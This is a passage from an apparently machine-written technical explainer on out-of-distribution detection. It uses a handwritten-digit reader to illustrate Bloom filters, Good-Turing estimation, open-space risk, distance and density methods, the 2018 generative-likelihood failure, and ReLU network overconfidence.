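The formula does not include the size of the input space, so 1.2 MB gives a 1% error rate whether the inputs are small images, large photographs or texts of any length. An attacker who has a copy of the filter would need only about a hundred tries to find an input that it wrongly accepts, so a builder who expects attacks should use hash functions that depend on a secret key.

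### Records of particular gaps

A system can also record that it lacks a specific piece of information. A hospital file might contain the entry "allergies: not asked". This is more useful than a blank because it shows that someone noticed the gap, and the entry can include how to fill it, such as whom to ask. Many databases mark missing entries with a special value, null, which can cause odd results. In the database language SQL, comparing a null with a number gives neither true nor false, so a patient whose age is null won't appear in a search for patients over 60 or in a search for patients aged 60 or under.

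Each recorded gap takes up memory, and someone or something has to notice it first. A list of gaps therefore can't replace the default rule, but it can add detail where that is useful.

Experiments on people suggest that recorded gaps can also take longer to use. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) describes 1981 work by Glucksberg and McCloskey on how people decide that they don't know something. Most people asked at the time whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush could have said "don't know" at once, because they had no relevant information. Someone who has some knowledge relevant to whether Kiev is in Ukraine, but not enough to be sure, takes longer to give the same answer. Glucksberg and McCloskey found that people were slower to say "don't know" after learning relevant facts that did not settle the question.

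They explained this with a two-stage model. People first search memory for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they immediately say "don't know". If they find something, they evaluate it, and may still say "don't know".

*Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended the work to stories, using six experiments. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when the story gave no information about the answer than when it stated that the answer was unknown. This fits the model, because a statement that something is unknown is itself a relevant fact that a reader has to find and evaluate.

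It is less certain what the first stage checks. Koriat (1995) describes one theory, in which an internal monitor checks whether the answer is in memory before trying to retrieve it, as a computer looks for a file's name in a directory before opening the file. Database programs often use Bloom filters in the same way, to avoid a slow search for a record that isn't there.

Other evidence suggests that people check how familiar the question is. In the experiments by Klin and colleagues, a question's familiarity was related to how quickly people answered "don't know" when the story didn't address it. Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues also found, in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, that familiarity with the prompt affected how often people answered "don't know". In 1987, Lynne Reder found that people who saw words from a question in advance were more likely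 to think they knew the answer, but no more likely to produce it. A familiarity check is quick, but it can accept a question the person can't answer or reject one they can, whereas a Bloom filter never rejects an item it has stored.

Egré and Bonnay relate the model to their distinction between uncertainty and unawareness. But a fast "don't know" need not come from unawareness, since anyone who understands the question about Thatcher already has the concepts of a prime minister and a toothbrush.

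### Estimating how much is still unseen

A Bloom filter can usually identify a new item once it arrives, but a builder may want to know in advance how often that will happen. I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. If n₁ items have appeared exactly once in N draws, then

chance that the next item is new ≈ n₁/N.

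Suppose clerks take 10,000 images that the digit reader refused and sort them by what they show, such as a letter A, a coffee ring or a staple. In 600 cases, the image is the only one of its kind. The chance that the next refused image will show a new kind of thing is then about 600/10,000, or 6%.

This follows if the images arrive independently from a process that doesn't change, because every order of arrival is then equally likely and any image in the pile could equally well have arrived last. An image arriving last would have been new if it is the only one of its kind in the pile, and 6% of the images are. The next image should therefore have about a 6% chance of being new.

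The estimate is exact on average. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in N draws is the sum of N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) over all kinds. Dividing by N gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is the chance that the Nth draw is of a kind that did not appear in the first N − 1. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is usually right to within a percentage point.

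The estimate does not identify or count the missing kinds, so the 6% could be spread over a thousand kinds or a billion. The estimate also applies only while the process stays the same, so it becomes useless if somebody redesigns the form.

The estimate also depends on how the clerks sort the images. No two scans are identical, so if every distinct image counted as its own kind, each of the 10,000 would have appeared once and the estimate would be 100%. This would be correct, since the next scan will almost certainly differ from all earlier ones in some pixel, but it wouldn't help anyone. To get a useful estimate, somebody has to decide which images count as the same kind.

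### A claimed limit on self-knowledge

All of these methods assume that a finite system can represent some of its own ignorance. Buono (2026) argues in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that this ability is limited in that no finite system, including any AI system, can come up on its own with the theorem that states its limits.

The argument applies to systems with a finite set of symbols, starting statements and rewriting rules, such as a rule that replaces "0 + x" with "x". The main theorem also requires that the system never contradict itself and that it be able to encode statements about itself as numbers. Buono constructs a sentence that amounts to "this system has a limit that it cannot prove", and argues that the system can neither prove nor refute it. Adding rules to prove the sentence produces a larger system with its own unprovable sentence.

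Much of this follows Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent system with enough arithmetic and a computable list of axioms leaves some true sentence unproved. The broader claim about awareness is much less secure. Buono assumes that because a program can list all of a system's derivations, it can always decide whether the system can derive a given statement. But, as with first-order logic, such a list can't in general show that a statement doesn't follow.

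Another step wrongly assumes that a finite system needs an infinite series of levels to represent itself. Programmers routinely write programs that print their own source code, so a finite system can contain a complete description of itself. Formal systems can also prove some things about their own limits. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that if its axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the sentence that Gödel's method constructs for it.

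The theorem, even if it is right, is about one sentence that describes the whole system, so it does not apply to ignorance about single inputs. Buono calls the result "existential, not total". The digit reader can refuse a picture of a shoe by comparing a score with a threshold, without making any statement about itself. It also can't encode such statements, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

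### Why learning is harder than looking things up

A Bloom filter's task is easier than a digit reader's, because every item either was stored or wasn't. A digit reader that stored its 60,000 training images in a Bloom filter would reject about 99% of new digits, because they would not match any stored image pixel for pixel, and would accept the other 1% by accident. A useful reader has to accept new images that are similar enough to the known ones. The training images alone do not determine how similar is enough, because a rule that accepts only those 60,000 images and a rule that accepts every possible image both fit the data perfectly.

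More examples of digits alone do not solve this. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who sees only examples from inside a set cannot always identify the set if the possibilities include every finite set and at least one infinite set. Suppose the set might be any finite collection of texts, or all texts. A teacher repeats one text until the learner guesses that the set contains only that text, then adds a second and repeats both until the learner guesses that the set contains just those two, and so on. A learner that can identify every finite set must eventually make each of these guesses. If the process continues forever, the teacher eventually shows every text, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on "all texts".

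The learner can avoid this problem if it rules out some sets in advance or also sees examples from outside the set. A builder rules out sets by choosing a type of network and a measure of similarity, and provides outside examples by collecting outliers. Both methods involve assumptions that the builder cannot confirm from the training digits.

People are less consistent about similarity than about facts. Hampton and colleagues asked 32 students to judge 150 statements, then to judge them again a week later. Some statements were general knowledge, some were about categories (such as whether something is a fruit), and some were about the students' own lives. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others could also say they were unsure, and were told to use "true" and "false" only if they were 100% certain.

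The "unsure" option raised the consistency of answers to general-knowledge questions from 82% to 90%. (To compare the groups fairly, the researchers counted "unsure" as "false" when they checked the "true" answers, and as "true" when they checked the "false" ones.) It made no real difference for categories, where consistency was 82% with two options and 81% with three, or for statements about the students' own lives. Each group had only 16 students, but further experiments in the paper supported the finding that the benefit was mostly limited to factual knowledge.

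A plausible explanation for the category result is that people call an olive a fruit when it seems similar enough to other fruit, and their sense of similarity varies from week to week. An "unsure" option would then give them two thresholds instead of one, and an olive near either threshold could still get a different answer the second time.

Deciding whether a stroke is similar enough to a 7 is more like making a judgment than remembering a fact. A trained network usually gives the same score to the same image, but the score can change when someone scans the page again or retrains the network. Adding a refusal option lets the builder send doubtful images to a person, but images near the refusal threshold will still switch between accepted and refused.

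### When finite experience settles every case

For some tasks, a finite amount of training can determine the right answer for inputs of every length. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) investigate when this happens, using tasks such as reversing a string of 0s and 1s.

A learner can reverse a string by storing each symbol under its position and then reading the positions backwards. If it has practised only on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has never used position 41, so nothing in its training determines what it should do there. It can instead keep a counter that goes up by one for each symbol it hears and down by one for each symbol it says. To find the next symbol to say, it looks up what it heard when the counter last had its current value. Longer strings take the counter to new values, but the learner only checks whether two values are the same.

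The second learner's next action depends only on whether it is receiving input or answering, which symbol it receives and which symbol it finds. All eight possible situations occur on strings of two symbols, so a string of 500 symbols requires more steps but presents no new situations.

A two-part theorem by He and Wu generalises this. Suppose a learner's actions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count. However long its training inputs are, another learner could behave identically on all of them but answer differently on some longer input. The philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus" is a rule of this kind. It gives the same result as "plus" if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so someone who has added only numbers below 57 has no evidence against it.

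The second part covers learners whose actions depend only on a fixed, finite set of situations. There are only finitely many rules for what to do in these situations, and each wrong rule has a shortest finite input on which it fails. Let N be the length of the longest of these inputs. A learner that is correct on every input up to length N is therefore correct on every longer input that its memory can hold.

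The experiments support the theory but also show that N can be much larger than a builder might hope. For each task, He and Wu calculate a lower limit, the length at which a correct procedure has met all its situations, which is nine symbols for binary addition. When they trained on sums of up to ten symbols, the system learned a wrong rule that worked on those sums and failed on longer ones. After training on up to twenty symbols, it correctly added between 99.2% and 100% of pairs of 100-bit numbers. Across six tasks, all 72 systems with shortened training did well on lengths they had practised, but none of the 21 trained below the lower limit worked reliably on longer inputs. Good results on the training data therefore did not show which systems had learned the right rule.

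They also compared their system with LSTMs and transformers, two standard kinds of neural network for sequences, after training on inputs of up to 40 symbols. Of the runs that learned the training lengths, 27 of their system's 30 also worked on lengths from 41 to 500, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for transformers. The comparison favours their system because they built its memory by hand to suit the theory and trained only the part that controls it. They note that other networks that succeeded on the hardest of these tasks also had a built-in stack or tape.

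A builder can look for this kind of gap without long inputs. In one test, He and Wu shifted the step count in some of their systems so that a short input appeared to come late in a long one, then checked whether the answers changed. On one arithmetic task, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and the same systems got 29% to 67% right at length 500. On three other tasks, almost no answers changed, and the systems got every answer right at length 500.

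If a task has only eight situations, a system could also keep a table with eight entries and mark which ones its training has covered. The unmarked entries would be a complete list of the gaps in its rule, even though the inputs have no maximum length. The system could still run out of memory without warning. The counters in He and Wu's system return to zero after a fixed number of steps, L. On a string longer than L, some lookups return the wrong symbol, and the controller cannot detect the errors. When the system reverses a random string of n bits, its expected accuracy is (L + ½(n − L))/n, which is 75% for a 120-bit string when L = 60.

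The theorem isn't much help in building a digit reader. The images are all the same size, so there are finitely many of them, and finite experience could settle every case only in the trivial sense that someone could label all 10¹⁸⁸⁸. No one knows how to reduce handwriting to eight situations, so the builder has to decide how far an image can differ from the training digits before the digit reader should refuse it.

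## Describing the known region by distance or density

The digit reader can model the region where its training digits lie and refuse any image outside it. The model can be a boundary around the data, a distance to stored examples, or a density, which estimates how common inputs are in each part of the space. These methods don't need examples of unknown inputs, but they depend heavily on which features of an image the system measures.

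### Open-space risk

Suppose a network reduces each image to two numbers. Its training images of the digit 1 cluster around the point (10, 0), and its images of 0 cluster around (−10, 0). A linear classifier might separate the two groups along the vertical axis and label everything to the right a 1. That includes the point (1000, 500), which is far from every training image. More images of 0 and 1 might move the line, but the region on each side would still be infinite.

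Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the space far from the training data open space, and define the risk of accepting inputs there. They draw a very large ball around the data and compute, inside that ball,

open-space risk = accepted volume in open space / total accepted volume.

The builder then looks for the classifier that minimises open-space risk + λ × training errors, where λ sets how much the errors count. The definition measures risk by volume on the grounds that, far from the data, there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so every point there is equally risky. It needs the ball because no probability distribution can spread evenly over an infinite space.

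A linear classifier does about as badly as possible on this measure. If the data fill a ball of radius r, the large ball has radius R, and the dividing line or plane passes through their shared centre, the risk in d dimensions is

1 − (r/R)ᵈ.

When R is ten times r, that fraction is 99% in two dimensions, and it approaches 100% as R or d grows. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the plane because no training image required a boundary that would exclude it.

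Their remedy adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. By their formula, the slab's risk still approaches 100% as the ball grows, because the formula divides by the accepted volume and most of a slab lies far from the data. They argue that the risk is zero because the slab's share of the ball shrinks to nothing, which is true of its share of the whole ball, but the formula doesn't measure that share. The slab is an improvement on accepting half of all space, but it is still unbounded.

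If the accepted region is bounded, the risk doesn't grow with the outer ball. Suppose the images of 1 fill a disc of radius 1 and the classifier accepts a disc of radius 1.1 around the same centre. The risk is then 1 − 1/1.21, or about 17%, however large the outer ball is. But with 784 pixels instead of two dimensions, the same 10% margin gives the accepted ball about 10³² times the volume of the ball that contains the data, so the risk is again almost 100%. The definition explains well why a region should be bounded, but it is a poor guide to how tight the boundary should be.

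### Penalising the accepted volume

Builders could apply the same idea to any classifier with an "unknown" output. One proposal is to train it to minimise

errors + λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × share of the input space accepted as known.

The volume term penalizes the classifier for accepting a larger region than necessary. The complexity term keeps that region from shrinking to the exact training images, since a region made of 60,000 separate specks is complicated to describe. The builder should add the terms rather than multiply them, because if volume multiplied the other terms, a classifier could bring the total to zero by refusing every input.

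The accepted share is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the input. A tree that tests one pixel and outputs "unknown" when its grey level is above 127 accepts exactly half of the space. The share is harder to measure for a neural network. The obvious method is to count how many random images the network accepts, but if it accepts one in a million, a sample of a thousand will almost always include none that it accepts, and training gets no signal about how to improve.

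A more serious problem for the digit reader is that a region's volume is a poor guide to the danger of accepting inputs from it. Letters and shoes take up so little of the input space that the reader could accept all of them without noticeably raising the penalty. Letters would take up a larger share if volume were measured in a compressed space, where a network has reduced each image to a few dozen numbers. But the penalty would then depend on what information the compression kept, and the curse of dimensionality would still make the region hard to map.

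### Boundaries, neighbours and ellipses

Older methods draw a bounded region directly. A one-class support vector machine looks for a boundary that separates most of the training examples from the origin, which stands in for everything unknown. It minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νm) × (ξ₁ + … + ξₘ)

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the m examples. Here Φ re-describes each input, w is a direction, ρ is the threshold, and ξᵢ is how far example i falls short of it. A larger ν, which lies between 0 and 1, makes it cheaper to leave examples outside.

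A one-class machine can accept an unbounded region. If Φ leaves inputs as they are, Scheirer and colleagues note, the machine accepts half of all space, like any other linear classifier. The usual choice of Φ makes the score a weighted sum of terms e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each of certain training examples. (Radial basis function networks use similar terms.) Each term fades to zero far from its example, so a positive threshold bounds the accepted region. If γ is too large, though, the region breaks into small patches around the training images and excludes most new digits. Scheirer and colleagues cite earlier findings that results are very sensitive to such settings, and a builder who has no examples of unknown inputs has little basis for choosing them.

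A simpler boundary is a ball. Deep SVDD, a 2018 method, trains a network to map all the training inputs close to one point c, then scores a new input by the distance ‖z − c‖, where z is the network's output. The network can meet this goal perfectly by mapping every possible input to c. Salehi and colleagues report that this happens if training goes on too long, and that an image of a shoe then gets the same score as an image of a digit.

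The nearest-neighbour method needs no training beyond the network that computes the features. The system stores the features of its training images and scores a new image by

‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

the distance to the kth nearest stored one. With k = 1, a single stray smudge in the training set would make the system accept everything that looks like that smudge, so builders often use a larger k. The accepted region can take any shape. If crossed and uncrossed 7s form two separate groups, it can cover both and leave out the gap between them.

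The Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. For each class c, the builder computes the average μ_c of the training features, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of an input with features z is then

D² = the smallest value, over all classes, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

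In the two-number example, suppose that among 1s the first number has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because it reflects slant, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Take one image at (16, 0) and another at (10, 4). A ball of radius 5 around (10, 0) contains the second image, which is 4 from the centre, but not the first, which is 6 away. Mahalanobis distance divides each difference from the centre by its standard deviation, so the first image is at 6/3 = 2 and the second at 4/1 = 4. If the 1s follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45, so a cutoff there accepts the first image and rejects the second. Nearest-neighbour distance would probably rank the two images the same way. For example, if the closest stored 1s were at (15, 0) and (10, 2), the distances would be 1 and 2.

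These methods use very different amounts of memory. For 60,000 training digits, 512 features per image and four bytes per number, the system stores the following in addition to the network itself:

| Method | What the system stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | A centre and a radius | 2 KB |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ten averages and one covariance matrix | 0.55 MB |
| Nearest neighbour | All 60,000 sets of features | 123 MB |

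The smaller descriptions make stronger assumptions. Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single ellipse. If crossed and uncrossed 7s form two groups, the average falls between them, and the rule treats that empty region as the most typical place for a 7.

Other methods train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it, and treat a badly rebuilt image as unknown. They rely on the network rebuilding new digits well and everything else badly. Salehi and colleagues note that neither always happens. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large error even when the reconstruction is otherwise perfect.

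### Density models and the 2018 result

For a bell curve in any number of dimensions, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus ½D², where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so refusing inputs with a large D means refusing inputs with a low density. A bell curve is too simple for raw images, but a neural network can represent a much more complicated density p(x). In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing any input to which the model gives a low density.

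One type of density model, a flow, uses an invertible function f to turn images into noise that follows a bell curve. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the first term on the right is the density of the noise, and the second corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. Training raises this total for the training images. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

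Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a leading flow at the time, and got the opposite of what they expected:

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

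The model trained on clothing assigned digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The difference was 1.125 bits per pixel, or 882 bits over 784 pixels, so a typical digit had about 10²⁶⁵ times the density of a typical item of clothing. A threshold that accepted most clothing would have accepted the digits too.

The problem also occurred in two kinds of density model other than Glow, throughout training, and when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods from five separately trained models. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles than to house numbers. Constant images, with the same value in every pixel, got the highest likelihood. This would matter for a digit reader, because an empty box on a form is almost a constant image.

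Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. Suppose a model is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the new data have the same mean as the training data but variance s². The average log density of the new data is a constant minus s²/(2σ²), so data that vary less score higher, even if they look nothing like the training data. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow in which f stretches space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts that house numbers will score higher whatever the model has learned. The researchers tested the explanation by making images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose.

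Researchers have since built much better image generators, but the problem remains. In 2025, Li and colleagues, who had tested the keyboard-and-porcupine network, used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a model that learns to remove noise from images, as the score. The model detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often restore a noisy texture accurately even though it had never trained on the texture collection.

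### Typical sets and estimation error

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). In many dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost none of the data. For example, a bell curve in 784 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each is densest at the centre, where the density is about 10¹⁷⁰ times that at a distance of 28. Yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 28, the square root of 784, because there is so much more space there. The region where samples usually fall is called the typical set. House numbers could similarly lie near the centre of the photographs' distribution, which would explain why a model that gives them a high likelihood never generates one.

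On this view, the detector should refuse inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For N inputs that arrive together, the test accepts them if

|average of log p(xₙ) + H| ≤ ε,

where −H is the average log density of data from the model and ε is the tolerance. The test had some successes, but its results on the same pair of image collections varied drastically from one model to another.

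Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. If a process that photographs clothes never produces a handwritten digit, the true density of digits is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. For example, if one-dimensional data form two narrow clusters around −1 and 1, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks near 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes the same argument with a similar example. It adds that builders normally choose between models by their likelihood on held-out data from the process that produced the training data, which can't reveal errors on other kinds of data.

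Results on detection alone can't settle the disagreement, because a model may detect unfamiliar images without having the right density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, another family of density models, do give lower likelihoods to the troublesome images. But its experiments suggest that the densities these models give to unfamiliar images can still be inaccurate.

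Estimation error seems the more likely cause of the 2018 result, since a correct model of clothing images should assign almost no density to images of digits. The typical-set argument is still a good reason not to treat the inputs with the highest density as the safest. Neither explanation gives a builder much reason to trust the likelihood of raw pixels.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it changes when someone stretches or squeezes the space. If a reversible function f rewrites each input x as f(x), the new density is

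p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

For example, let x be the darkness of the ink on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose its probability density is 2x, so dark ink is more common. One scanner might record x, another x² and a third x⁴. All three recordings contain the same information, because we can calculate any one of them from any other.

| Recorded value | Density of pale ink (x = 0.2) | Density of dark ink (x = 0.8) |
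|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.78 |

A detector that rejects low-density inputs would rate pale ink as more anomalous with the first scanner and dark ink as more anomalous with the third. With the second, it could not distinguish them. The typicality test would not help with the second scanner either, because every input has exactly the average log density and passes. Le Lan and Dinh show that rewriting can flatten almost any density in this way and can also produce almost any chosen ranking.

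Le Lan and Dinh propose as a principle that, with unlimited data, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how it is represented. The digit reader's builder could simply use the fixed format in which the images arrive, but that format would then determine which images count as strange, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that builders should state their assumptions about what makes an input unusual and build them into the method. Mahalanobis distance partly satisfies their principle, since it stays the same when the features are stretched or rotated, though not when they are bent.

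Li and colleagues show that typicality involves the same kind of choice. In the 784-dimensional bell curve, a point at the centre is very unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. A point with every coordinate equal to 1 lies exactly 28 from the centre, as expected, but its average is far too high.

The ratio p(x | unknown)/p(x) does not depend on how the inputs are represented, because changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also proportional to the probability that x is unknown, which is what the builder wants to know. But it requires a density for unknown inputs, so the builder must collect examples of them or make assumptions about them.

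### When a better fit detects worse

Improving the bottom half of that ratio may not help without the top half. Li and colleagues give a simple case in which the known inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and the unknown ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the known inputs perfectly, but it gives −1 and 1 the same suspicion score, although 1 is much more likely to be unknown. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the known inputs very badly, but larger inputs now always get higher suspicion scores, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best any detector can do in this case. If the unknown inputs were around −2 instead, the same move would make detection much worse.

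They found the same conflict in real networks. They fitted one bell curve per class, the model behind Mahalanobis distance, to the features of a network trained on ImageNet. Then they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all features alike. The fit to ImageNet got steadily worse, while detection of unknown objects got steadily better. They also trained flows of different sizes on photographs of celebrities. The flows with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point detection declined as the fit improved.

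A model can also fit irrelevant details. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that has learned how common each breed is will typically treat a dog as 100 times more suspicious than a cat, which is useless for detecting cars. The builder would want a coarser description that ignores breed, but choosing one requires some idea of what counts as unknown.

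### Features the network never learned

Distance can be measured between the features of a trained network instead of between pixels, because the features describe shapes and objects better. But a classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any feature that also tells cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely.

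To find out how much of the problem came from the features rather than the distance, they trained a linear classifier for each of four ImageNet networks to separate known from unknown images by their features. A real detector would not have examples of the unknown images to learn from, but even with them the classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the hardest collection. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible error. The term is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but the test shows that much of the needed information is either missing from the features or hard to extract.

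Variation in the other features can also hide a difference in a useful one. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on known images. D² then has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of about 32. If images of an unknown object differ from the known ones by a shift of 5 in a single feature, their average D² is only about 25 higher, and the AUROC is about 0.7. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC above 0.999.

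When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose the most useful combinations of features, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others. Combining Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence helped on some collections but not consistently.

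### Broad pre-training

The obvious reply is that a network trained on three classes, or even a thousand, has seen too little. Pre-training on a much wider range of images gives a network reasons to learn features that its final task would not require, including those that separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps. Their comparison of networks includes a small one trained only on ImageNet and a very large one, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pre-trained on images at the scale of the internet. With the largest logit as the score, the FPR95 fell as follows:

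| Unknown images | Small network (ResNet-18) | Large pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the ImageNet classes | 84.6% | 44.8% |
| Textures | 57.1% | 34.4% |

The two networks differ in size, design and training method as well as in data, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the pre-training images. Some of it probably did, since changing only the training method, with the same ImageNet images and a network of the same size, made little difference to the result on unknown objects.

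This is a large improvement, but the best network still accepted almost half of the unknown objects. Part of the reason seems to be that the features of known and unknown images overlapped. Even a detector trained on the answers, using this network's features, had an AUROC more than 0.05 below 1 on these objects, and this gap had narrowed very slowly as networks grew. The best practical detector did clearly worse, mostly because it could not determine which features to use.

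Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that scale does not fix the underlying mismatch, since a classifier learns features for telling classes apart, not for detecting unknown inputs. This is a fair criticism of relying on scale alone, but a builder only needs features that separate the known inputs from the unknown ones likely to arrive, and wider training makes that more likely.

For the digit reader, this suggests starting with a network pre-trained on letters, symbols and several scripts, then measuring an input's distance from the ten digits in the network's features. Such a network would have had to learn what distinguishes a 5 from an S, which training on digits alone doesn't require. Pre-training on letters uses examples from outside the task, but the builder doesn't have to label them "unknown", and the pre-training can also help with symbols that nobody collected.

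## Uncertainty estimates and how they fail far from the data

The builder can look at how uncertain the digit reader's answer is instead of modelling the images. If no digit has a clearly larger softmax share than the others, perhaps the image isn't a digit. This check takes little extra computation, because the network computes the shares anyway. But the shares come from the same calculation as the answer, and ordinary training doesn't control that calculation on inputs far from the training digits.

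### Why confidence grows with distance

Most image networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and non-zero, the whole network is a single linear formula. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one formula in each. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that such a network's confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction away from the origin.

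The proof follows an input x as someone multiplies it by a growing number t. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that extends to infinity and stay there. In that region, the logit of class c is

t × (v_c · x) + a_c,

where v_c and a_c are fixed. The class with the largest v_c · x pulls ahead of every other class at a steady rate, and softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a share that approaches 100%. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and regions where two classes have the same v_c, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

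Suppose a two-class network trained on inputs x between −3 and 3 has learned a logit difference of 0.5x between the classes. Its confidence is 73% at x = 2 but 99.995% at x = 20, far outside the training range. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant, but after dividing by 10, confidence still reaches 99.995% at x = 200. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the inputs farthest from the training data get the highest confidence.

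Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits are weighted sums of the same terms e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) that one-class support vector machines use, so far from all the training examples every logit approaches zero and the shares become equal. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every share is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

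r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

where α measures how much the weights of two classes can differ in total. For K = 10, ε = 0.05, α = 100 and γ = 1, the distance is 2.35. Beyond it, each digit gets between 5% and 15%.

Whether this guarantee is useful depends on γ. If grey levels run from 0 to 1 and two handwritten 7s differ by 0.25 in each of 100 pixels, they are 2.5 apart, so the network could be as unsure about a new 7 as about a shoe. Setting γ to 0.01 avoids this, but the guarantee then holds only beyond a distance of 23.5. The largest possible distance between two images, one all black and the other all white, is 28, so the guarantee would cover hardly any images.

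### Confidence on valid images

The ReLU theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. But this limit gave almost no protection against overconfidence in tests by Hein and colleagues. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on MNIST digits, the median factor was only 1.5. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network still had over 95% confidence on 98.7% of the images. For three networks trained on house numbers or photographs, the figure was above 99%.

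### Repairs

One remedy is a form of outlier exposure that uses noise instead of collected images. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with blurred noise and penalised high confidence on it. In a stricter version, a search first altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and the network then trained on the altered image. The digit network's average confidence changed as follows:

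| Images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Altered-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test digits | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| Letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |

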